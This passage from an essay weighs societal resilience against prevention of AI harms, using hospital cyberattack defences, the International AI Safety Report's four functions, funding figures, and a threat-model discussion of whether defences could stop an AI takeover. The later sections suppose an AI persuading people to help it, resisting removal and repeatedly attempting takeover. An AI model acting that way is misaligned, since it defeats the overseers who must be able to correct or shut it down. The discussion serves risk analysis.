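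The effects of these measures multiply. With invented figures, suppose gangs make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success closes a hospital for ten days. Hospitals then lose 1,000 days a year. If avoidance halves the attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedies cut each closure to four days, the loss is:

500 × 0.05 × 4 = 100 days

Each measure has only a modest effect alone, but together they prevent 90% of the damage. If a new model let attackers make ten times as many attempts, however, hospitals would again lose 1,000 days a year, even with all the defences in place.

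The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts such measures into four functions. "Adapt" is only one of them, so the word has a narrower meaning there than in climate policy.

| Function | Examples for AI-enabled cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Resist: make a shock less likely or less severe | More than one proof of identity at login; regular checks for software flaws |
| Absorb: keep essential services running | Separate networks; automatic shutdown of infected systems while backups take over |
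| Recover: restore normal service | Rebuilding from offline copies without paying a ransom |
| Adapt: reduce vulnerability to the next shock | Rewards for better security; reporting incidents so that others can learn from them |

These are all standard precautions against human hackers, and hospitals should probably take them even if AI never improves again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that there is little evidence of how well they work against AI. It also warns that defensive research can help attackers, because an AI that finds software flaws for a hospital can also find them for a gang. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws, reportedly stopped people from exploiting one in 2025. But the advantage can shift either way, and one study the experts cite suggests that attackers currently have it in biology.

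Some harms would call for larger changes. If AI took many people's jobs, governments could pay for retraining and unemployment insurance, but these are meant to support workers until they find other jobs. If most jobs disappeared for good, a country might have to find a new way to distribute income. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes this tension between coping, which preserves the existing system, and transformation, which replaces parts of it. It is close to Read's complaint about ordinary climate adaptation, since retraining, like a higher sea wall, is a way of coping.

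Spending on AI resilience is small compared with spending on climate adaptation, which receives about 27% of climate finance according to an OECD estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite. The UK AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting society's systems. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on resilience. Even if it spent all of that on resilience, that would be 5% of the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners have pledged for the Stargate data centres.

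### Buying time, or an excuse to keep building

Resilience might also help to prevent AI doom by giving people more time. An AI trying to take over would have to get through people's defences, and better defences would require a more capable AI to defeat them. If AI capability doubled every four months, defences that raised the required capability eightfold would add a year. Researchers could use that year to work on alignment, and governments to negotiate a halt. Defences would also help governments function during smaller AI disasters, when they would most need to agree on what to do.

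The time could be very short, though. If capability doubled every month, as it might if AI took over AI research, the same defences would gain only three months. Governments are also slow to adapt. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that by the time policymakers have clear evidence about AI, it may be too late to act on it. Understanding a danger may not be enough either. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood. They also want companies to release new systems in stages, which gives everyone else more time to prepare.

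Resilience would probably fail altogether against a superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who co-chairs the UN panel, said in September 2026 that if AI keeps improving and nobody solves alignment, it is "almost certain" that some AIs will be "smart enough to go through our defenses". According to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), he thinks serious danger requires an AI with a bad goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that let it act. Resilience changes only the surroundings, which include people, and an AI could persuade people to help it.

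Hospitals can tolerate a few successful attacks because they recover, but humanity can't recover from extinction. Suppose defences stop 999 out of every 1,000 attempts at a takeover, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A real superintelligence would also learn from its failures. But a failed attempt might alert people in time to shut the AI down, so it might not get a thousand chances. Defences are therefore most useful against an AI that is dangerous but still weak enough to stop, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people will learn enough while AI is at that stage.

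Bernardi and colleagues consider loss of control, but their example is gradual, with companies, governments and armies handing decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. Governments could require human approval for the most important decisions, and could remove a harmful AI from its post much as competition authorities break up a monopoly. Removal works only while the AI can't resist. They also suggest investing in making AIs act as people wish even where people can't supervise them. This is alignment, so their strongest protection against loss of control is a form of prevention.

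The other objection is that resilience may give companies an excuse to continue. Climate activists are similarly suspicious of adaptation, but the suspicion has more basis here because Bernardi and colleagues themselves present adaptation as a way to make the open release of AI models acceptable. If defences halved the harm from each dangerous system, but governments then allowed three times as many, total harm would rise by half. Nobody seems to have tested whether hearing about resilience makes people less willing to support a halt. The climate experiments suggest it might not, but they tested the public and farmers, not companies with billions of dollars at stake. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio complained that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solutions, and say they are locked in a race to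 make AI more powerful.

This is a reason to be careful about what resilience can justify, but not a reason to neglect it. Existing models can already help criminals and would still exist during a halt, so hospitals would still need offline backups. People who want a halt can fully support such measures, but they should object when a company cites those measures as a reason to build an AI that they could not stop.
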